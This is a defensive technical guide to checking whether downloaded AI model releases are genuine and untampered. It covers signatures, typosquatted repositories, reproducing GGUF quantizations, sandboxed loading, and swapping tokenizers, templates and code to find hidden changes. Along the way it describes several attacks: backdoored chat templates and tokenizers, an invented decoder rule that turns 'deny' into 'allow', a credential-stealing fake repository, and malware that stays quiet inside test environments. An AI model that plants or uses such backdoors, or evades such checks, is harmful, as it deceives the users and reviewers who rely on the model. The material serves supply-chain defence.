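Developers who sign with ordinary certificates have to distribute those certificates safely. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* gives instructions for downloading the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model, so anyone who controlled that service could replace both. A user who had kept the certificate from an earlier download would notice the change.

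With Sigstore, a thief who takes over the developer's signing account can produce valid signatures without stealing a long-lived key. Each signature leaves an entry in the public log, and PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. The log helps only if someone is watching it, and they may not notice a false signature until after people have downloaded the files.

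### Who signs releases, and which files they cover

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The signatures cover the weights, configuration files, tokenizers and related files. NVIDIA doesn't mention chat templates or Python code by name, but it says the manifest lists all model files, so both should be included.

One of NVIDIA's screenshots shows a "Signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check such copies against NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature proves that NVIDIA published the copy but doesn't prove that the files match Meta's.

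IBM signs Granite models but still labels the feature experimental. Its verification command checks the whole folder except Git's data, so the tokenizer, any separate chat template and any custom code must match the manifest.

Reviewers can't expect most downloads to have a signature covering every file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) calls such complete signing rare on open hubs. It describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, while people continue to edit templates and metadata. The paper's attack works in that situation, but it would fail if the developer signed the whole release and the user verified it before running the model. Fogel and colleagues report that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or build records.

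A valid signature gives no protection until someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. One exception is a Sigstore add-on for Kubernetes, software that manages groups of servers. The add-on checks signatures before the model server starts, but only for workloads that an administrator has labelled. Any check should cover the same local copy that the program will load, because one of the Diffusers flaws came from a gap between what was checked and what was loaded.

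### Lookalike accounts, reused names and stolen credentials

A signature or hash does not help someone who starts from the wrong repository. In May 2026 the security vendor HiddenLayer found a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` that imitated OpenAI's `openai/privacy-filter`. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI had released the genuine model, which finds personal information in text, only the month before.

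According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the impostor copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and kept the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main change was an instruction to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems. The Python script first printed fake training output. A function presented as a file integrity check then fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, while on Mac and Linux it failed without an error message.

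Leaving `trust_remote_code` off wouldn't have protected these users, because they started the script themselves. Pinning the revision wouldn't have stopped the malware's behaviour from changing, since the attacker could edit the command on the other website without touching the repository. Comparing the repository with OpenAI's files would have revealed the added scripts immediately.

The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names following one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download count is therefore an unreliable measure of the number of victims, and popularity is poor evidence that a repository is genuine.

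Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* also covered the case, but both press reports rely on HiddenLayer, so neither independently confirms its findings. HiddenLayer published the hashes of the malicious files, so other researchers who have copies can check its analysis. Hugging Face took the repository down.

HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories from an account called `anthfu`. One was named `DeepSeek-V4-Pro`, and several had names that suggested GGUF conversions of popular models. Users who know to look for a developer's official account may be less careful about repackagers, since anyone can legitimately publish a conversion.

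If a developer deletes or renames an account and the hub lets someone else register the old name, programs that load the model by name may fetch the new owner's files. Pinning a commit prevents this, because the new owner's repository won't contain that commit and loading will fail.

An attacker with stolen credentials can publish files under the real publisher's name. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion into its systems that July and reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (its hosted applications).

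### Choosing a reference copy

A reviewer looking for the genuine upstream release should start outside the hub. Developers usually link to their hub account from their website, research paper or code repository, and following that link is safer than using the hub's search or trending list. The reviewer should then compare the account name in the link with the one on the page, letter by letter. On Hugging Face, a verified badge is further evidence that the account is genuine, but Siddiq and colleagues point out that the badge confirms an organisation's identity and doesn't mean that anyone has audited its models.

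A repackaged model's card normally declares a base model, the model from which the repackager made it. Like the source fields in a GGUF file, this is only the repackager's word. It can also skip a step. If someone fine-tunes a model and someone else converts the result to GGUF, the GGUF's card may name the original model instead of the fine-tuned one. The reviewer should find each step and compare every release with the one it directly came from:

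| Release | Compare it with | What should match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy on another account or hub | The original repository | Every model file | The README |
| Quantized safetensors release | The full-precision release | Tokenizer, chat template and custom code | Weights, their index file and the quantization settings in `config.json` |
| GGUF conversion | The full-precision release | Chat template, vocabulary and special tokens | The file format, and the weights if quantized |
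| Fine-tuned model | Its base model | Custom code, and usually the tokenizer | Weights, and sometimes the template and generation settings |

Upstream files change, so the version matters too. The upload date helps to find the right upstream commit, which the reviewer should record with the file hashes so that a colleague can repeat the comparison.

### Why a converted file has a different hash

Converting a model to another file format changes its hash, even if the weights stay the same. Quantization changes the weights too, and two people can get different results from quantizing the same model without either tampering with it.

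Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, trace this to the way llama.cpp rounds weights. For many GGUF formats, it divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. The search uses calculations of the form $a \times b + c$. Some builds round once, after the addition, while others also round after the multiplication. When two candidate scales are almost equally good, this difference can change which one the software chooses, and therefore the numbers it stores for that block. When Liu and Tsai quantized one model with default settings on an Apple computer and a Linux PC, the output differed between the two machines for three of the four formats they tried.

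#### Can anyone reproduce a published file?

Liu and Tsai also examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded the compiler, processor type and rounding settings that the publisher had used, because GGUF has no field for that information. Liu and Tsai therefore count the share that others can independently verify as 0 out of 198. The full-precision weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the repositories.

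They then tried to reproduce eight files by one publisher, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version from each of four Qwen repositories. The model cards didn't give enough information to reproduce any of the 4-bit files, because they left out the number format of each array and the rounding setting. With these details, seven of the eight files rebuilt on a PC had exactly the same weights as the published ones. For the smallest model's 4-bit file, the number of matching arrays rose from 260 to all 335. The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp, and at best 170 of its 339 arrays matched.

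Some publishers also use an importance matrix, a set of statistics used in quantization that indicates which weights matter most. Recalculating it from the same text gave slightly different values. Quantizing with these values changed 141 of the smallest model's 335 arrays, so an exact match requires the publisher's own importance matrix.

When Liu and Tsai compared the outputs of the two machines, the GGUF metadata was identical and only the weights differed. A reviewer can therefore expect the template and tokenizer fields to match exactly, even when the file's hash differs. Metadata can still differ harmlessly because quantizing with an importance matrix records local file paths, or because the converter version is different.

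However, reproducing the quantization step doesn't show that the template is genuine. Liu and Tsai started from the repackager's full-precision GGUF, which already contained a template and tokenizer. If the repackager had altered the template in that file, the reproduction would have copied the alteration and still matched. Ruling this out requires starting from the original developer's files. Liu and Tsai did this for one repository, and converting the developer's safetensors files reproduced the repackager's full-precision GGUF byte for byte.

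#### Converting the model or comparing its metadata

The safest option is to convert the upstream release oneself instead of using the repackager's file. This requires enough disk space for the full-precision weights, and the converter should run in isolation because it may load the release's custom tokenizer code. An organisation can also turn off the combined rounding with the compiler setting `-ffp-contract=off`, so that two employees with different machines are more likely to get the same hash. This barely affected quality in Liu and Tsai's test. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

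If conversion isn't practical, the reviewer can extract the metadata from the GGUF file and compare it field by field with the upstream tokenizer, template and configuration. This covers most of the hidden behaviour that a repackager could add outside the weights, but it doesn't check the repackager's weights.

Checking that the weights are close to one's own conversion only partly fills this gap. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights, spread evenly, without exceeding the ordinary variation between machines. Their statistical test also did not detect a targeted change to the embedding layer.

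#### Build records

The original developer's signature doesn't cover a converted file. As *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes, each transformation requires new hashes and a new signature. The repackager can sign the converted file, but a dishonest repackager can also sign a backdoored file.

A build record can link a file to its source by listing the inputs and tools that produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from ordinary software development, grades how well a build process protects and documents its output. For a GGUF file, a useful record would include the hashes of the upstream weights and importance matrix, the converter's version, the rounding setting and the format of each array. Others could then repeat the build and check that it produces the same file, which would be much stronger evidence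 than the record alone.

A model bill of materials, such as CycloneDX's ML-BOM, lists a model's components. It can help a reviewer find the base model, but listing a component doesn't prove that the file came from it.

### What hub scanners look for

Hubs do some checking of their own. Siddiq and colleagues compared five of them as of October 2025:

| Hub | Automated scanning | Other protection |
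|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Malware, unsafe pickle files, leaked passwords and keys, and two vendors' scanners | Verified badges, file badges and warnings about custom code |
| ModelScope | None documented | A warning about custom code after download |
| OpenCSG | None documented | Community guidelines |
| PyTorch Hub | None documented | A prompt before running a repository's code |
| OpenMMLab | None documented | Maintainers review every contribution |

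Hugging Face has the most thorough scanning of the five hubs. One of its tools, TruffleHog, mainly protects publishers, because it searches for secrets they uploaded by accident. None of the hubs fully isolates custom code when a user loads a model.

The backdoored templates that Fogel and colleagues uploaded passed these scans. Their only published evidence is a screenshot showing an altered Phi-4 model with a completed scan and no warnings. They removed the files from the hub after the test.

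It is unclear whether Hugging Face has since added a scanner for templates or tokenizers. Reviewers should assume these files are unchecked unless Hugging Face documents one.

### When the developer is the party in doubt

If the original developer may have planted the backdoor, confirming that the files came from that developer doesn't show they are safe, but hashes and signatures still have some uses. If a reviewer finds a backdoor in a signed release, the developer can't easily blame a repackager. Hashes also let organisations share the work of reviewing, because two reviewers whose files have the same hash know they have examined the same file. Comparing copies downloaded from different hubs or through different accounts may show whether the developer gives some users different files.

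As with custom code, a partial reference can reduce how much the reviewer has to read. The developer's previous model may have a nearly identical template, and many models reuse an established tokenizer. Differences are less suspicious here than in a plain conversion, since a new model has good reasons to differ, but the reviewer can concentrate on them and ask what each one is for.

Converting the weights oneself doesn't solve this problem. Liu and Tsai exclude malicious original weights from their method because an accurate conversion preserves whatever the developer put there. A developer can even design full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them. Tests of the model's behaviour should therefore use the quantized version that people will run.

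## Testing a release against trusted parts

After reading the files and finding a genuine upstream copy, a reviewer can load the release on an isolated machine to see what it does to the host. The reviewer can also replace its parts with trusted ones, while keeping the weights the same, to see which part changes the generated text.

### Loading the release in isolation

TensorFlow's security policy treats using an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code and advises doing it in a sandbox. PyTorch's policy gives similar advice and recommends distributing weights and Python code separately. Cybersecurity agencies from several countries, including the UK and the US, revised their joint guidance in March 2026. According to a summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the new version covers quarantining AI data before internal use and testing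 whether models behave as expected.

A container may not be enough to isolate the release, because it shares the host's operating-system kernel. The documentation for TorchServe, PyTorch's model server, warns that loading an untrusted model archive in a container doesn't guarantee isolation. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel. It should contain no passwords, access keys or company files, and the reviewer should delete it afterwards.

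Inside that machine, a container is still a convenient way to restrict the test. In this command, `review-image` is an invented name for an image with Python, Transformers and the tracing program strace:

```bash
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --env HF_HOME=/tmp/hf \
  --volume "$PWD/release:/release:ro" \
  --volume "$PWD/load.py:/load.py:ro" \
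  review-image \
  strace -f -e trace=%file,%process,%network python /load.py \
  2> trace.txt
```

The command blocks the network and makes every file read-only except those in a temporary folder. Strace records each file that the program opens, each process it starts and each connection it attempts. With no network, the trace may show only that the code tried to look up an address. To find out which address, a reviewer needs a local name server that logs requests without forwarding them.

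The script `load.py` should generate some answers as well as load the model. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) traced 145,000 models from three hubs with a tool called ModelShield and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Of these, 22 acted during loading and 19 only when the model ran. One gave an outsider a command line on the user's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

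#### Reading the trace

Loading a model can produce thousands of log entries, most of them from the libraries. A library may read `/proc/cpuinfo` to identify the processor, but malware may read the same file to collect information about the machine. In an earlier study cited by Ali and Case, 84% of the models flagged for suspicious system calls were false alarms. ModelShield reduces this problem by linking each call to the model operation that caused it.

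A reviewer with one release can run the same script on a trusted model of the same architecture, in the same container, and look for entries that appear only in the suspect model's trace. This should work fairly well because ordinary models interact with the host in much the same ways. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) listed the interactions they expected during loading, inference and training, and flagged everything else. They report almost no false alarms on 77,974 models from Hugging Face.

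#### What isolated loading misses

On a test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, ModelShield caught 47 of the malicious files and flagged none of the harmless ones. PickleScan, a static scanner, caught 79 but also flagged 16 harmless files.

ModelShield's result is less bad than it looks, because 23 of the 37 files it missed ran harmlessly, and most of those just printed a message. Another nine failed because the test machine lacked a package or the attack was written for Windows. ModelShield caught five of these nine after Ali and Case installed the missing packages. A test machine should therefore have the same operating system and packages as the machine that will run the model.

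Ali and Case also ran static scanners on 10,000 of the public models and checked the 565 that the scanners flagged. Eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. One of the three it missed read a sensitive file and did nothing else, which ModelShield doesn't count as an attack. A reviewer checking a single release can be stricter and ask why a language model would open that file.

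Malicious code may also activate only on a certain date, with a certain input or on a machine that doesn't look like a test environment. Testers may trigger some of it by setting the clock forward and leaving fake credentials in the usual places. But code that checks for one company's network name will stay inactive on any other network, so a clean trace doesn't replace reading the code.

A trace also can't reveal a hidden instruction in a template or a swapped word in a tokenizer. Digregorio and colleagues exclude attacks on a model's predictions from their threat model.

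### Exchanging one part at a time

In the substitution test, the reviewer keeps the release's weights, takes the model code, tokenizer and chat template each from either the release or a trusted source, and looks for changes in the text. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or four for a GGUF file, which has no custom code.

The trusted code can be the Transformers implementation, if there is one, or the upstream developer's code if the suspect is a repackager. Every combination should use the trusted configuration and generation settings, or these become a fourth part to exchange. Combinations that include shipped code have to run in isolation. Each should run in a new process and save its results for a separate program to compare, because malicious code could otherwise interfere with the comparison.

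Testing all eight combinations can reveal parts that work together. Suppose an altered template adds an invisible character to some prompts, and altered code changes the answer when it finds that character. The answer changes only when both altered parts are present, so testing one at a time in an otherwise trusted set would show no change in the answers, although the altered template would still add the character to the rendered prompt.

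Mixed combinations can also fail when nobody has hidden anything. For example, a fine-tuned model may have a new turn marker in both its template and its tokenizer. The trusted tokenizer would split that marker into ordinary tokens, and the answers might get worse.

#### Comparing each stage

Comparing only the final answers shows that something differs but not where. The reviewer should save the result of every stage:

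| Stage | How closely it should match | Likely source of a first difference here |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered prompt | Exactly, with the same clock and options | Chat template, or the special tokens that it inserts |
| Input token ids | Exactly | Tokenizer, or an engine that adds a token |
| Logits | Within a small numerical tolerance | Model code, or a different engine or precision |
| Chosen token ids | Exactly, except for near-ties | Generation settings or a custom `generate` method |
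| Decoded text | Exactly, for the same ids | Tokenizer's vocabulary or decoder |

The part to inspect is the first stage where the two versions differ, because everything before it matched. Later differences may follow from the first. To check the later stages separately, the reviewer can give both versions the same trusted input at each one, for example by decoding the same list of ids with both tokenizers.

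Logits need a tolerance because computers round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The chosen ids can then differ too. If two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may go a different way. It is better to give both versions the same prompt and the same saved answer, then compare their predictions at each position:

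$$d=\max_{i\in K}\left|\log p_i^{\text{shipped}}-\log p_i^{\text{trusted}}\right|$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and $K$ contains every token that is among the 20 most likely under either version. $K$ includes both lists because a backdoor might promote a token that is very unlikely under the trusted version.

Running the trusted version several times shows how large $d$ is without any tampering. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared engines and found that the typical difference in the top token's log-probability was mostly below 0.01. A difference of 0.1 changes a probability by about 10%, so it deserves an explanation. The paper tested models with 4 to 30 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, and heavily quantized models may vary more. The reviewer should also check the largest difference for each prompt, since an average over thousands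 of prompts could hide one that activates a backdoor.

### An invented case

Suppose a company downloads a repackaged model to screen requests for access to its server room. The model must output "allow" or "deny", each of which is a single token. The test request comes from a visitor without a badge.

The rendered prompt and all the input ids match the trusted version. At the first output position, both versions of the code give "deny" a logit of 9.2 and "allow" a logit of 4.1. The network therefore prefers "deny" by odds of $e^{5.1}$, or about 164 to 1, and every combination chooses its id, 731. The displayed answers are different:

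| Code | Tokenizer | Template | Chosen id | Displayed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | 731 | deny |
| Shipped | Trusted | Trusted | 731 | deny |
| Trusted | Trusted | Shipped | 731 | deny |
| Shipped | Trusted | Shipped | 731 | deny |
| Trusted | Shipped | Trusted | 731 | allow |
| Shipped | Shipped | Trusted | 731 | allow |
| Trusted | Shipped | Shipped | 731 | allow |
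| Shipped | Shipped | Shipped | 731 | allow |

The answer changes only when the tokenizer is swapped, and the change happens after the network has chosen the correct id. NVIDIA calls this a decoding attack. The reviewer opens `tokenizer.json` and finds that the vocabulary matches upstream, but the `decoder` entry has an extra rule that replaces "deny" with "allow". The rule applies only to output, so it doesn't affect the input ids. A round-trip test would have caught it only if the test text included the word "deny".

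Replacing the tokenizer fixes the problem. Without the saved ids, the company might have blamed the network and tried a better prompt or more training, which wouldn't have helped because the network was already giving the right answer.

### Differences that nobody planted

The same weights can produce quite different results in different software. Pape and colleagues ran five models in Transformers and five other engines, with the same prompts, hardware and requested settings. The largest gap was for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, which solved 78.5% of the maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark with Transformers but only 61.9% with Ollama. The two engines gave different answers to more than 360 of the 1,319 problems.

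Much of that gap came from two of Ollama's defaults. Ollama added a start-of-text token to prompts that the researchers had already formatted, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 percentage points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. In a separate test, turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Someone who compared only the scores might have suspected tampering. A stage-by-stage comparison would show the extra token in the input ids. It would also show the penalty's effect, because the chosen ids would differ even though the network's raw logits matched.

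Other differences can't be corrected by changing a single setting. Many engines save time by reusing calculations for the start of a prompt. Turning this off in Ollama changed the same model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, by 3.5 points, or seven questions. LMDeploy could choose arbitrarily between tokens with identical logits. Pape and colleagues found that no single numerical optimization consistently raised or lowered scores.

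Safety test results can vary too. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks differed by 8.9 points between engines. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes jailbreaks that depend on numerical precision, so a quantized model that nobody has tampered with may answer a prompt that the original refuses. Ordinary bugs also cause differences. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) identified 28 root causes of bugs in five engines and concluded that tests need to look for more than crashes.

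All eight combinations should therefore run in the same version of the same engine, with the same settings, precision and batch size (the number of prompts processed together). This should produce far fewer false alarms than the comparisons between engines. An unexplained difference in the rendered prompt or the decoding of fixed ids is much stronger evidence of an altered file than a three-point drop on a benchmark, though it may still result from a mistake. A backdoor that changed only a few benchmark answers could easily go unnoticed among ordinary differences.

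### How many prompts a blind test needs

In the four-condition experiment by Fogel and colleagues, the researchers knew the trigger and added it to the prompts themselves. A reviewer doesn't know it and has to hope that it turns up. If the trigger occurs in a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent prompts contains it is:

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

Each prompt has a probability of $1-p$ of not containing the trigger, so the probability that all $n$ miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 10,000, the results are:

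| Prompts tested | Chance of including the trigger |
|---|---|
| 500 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% |

These figures assume that the backdoor works every time and that the reviewer always notices. If both happen with probability $q$, $pq$ replaces $p$ in the formula. The smallest Llama model in the tests by Fogel and colleagues included the attacker's visible link only 39% of the time. At that rate, a 95% chance of catching the backdoor would take about 77,000 prompts, even if the reviewer spotted every link.

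The formula also assumes independent prompts, so 500 versions of one question count for much less than 500 different questions. Repeating a benchmark adds no new prompts. The most doubtful assumption is that the test prompts resemble real users' prompts. If the trigger never appears in a benchmark, $p$ is zero for the test, and no number of benchmark questions will reveal it. Prompts from the company's own records are better, as long as they stay on the isolated machine.

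Passing a benchmark is weak evidence that a release has no backdoor. If 500 independent prompts show nothing wrong, and the test would have caught any trigger they contained, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the trigger occurs in less than about 0.6% of similar prompts. A service that handles 100,000 such prompts a day could still activate the backdoor nearly 600 times a day.

Reading a short template can provide much stronger evidence, because a reviewer who understands all its conditions has covered every possible prompt. This holds only if the reviewer has the template the engine actually uses and reads it correctly.

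Some tokenizer checks can be exhaustive too. Decoding every id in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes little time and would expose the altered rule in the server-room example, though not a rule that applies only to a combination of tokens. But nobody can read billions of weights and work out which phrases would activate a backdoor. It therefore makes sense to check the template and tokenizer directly and save most of the test prompts for the weights and any code that the reviewer couldn't fully understand.
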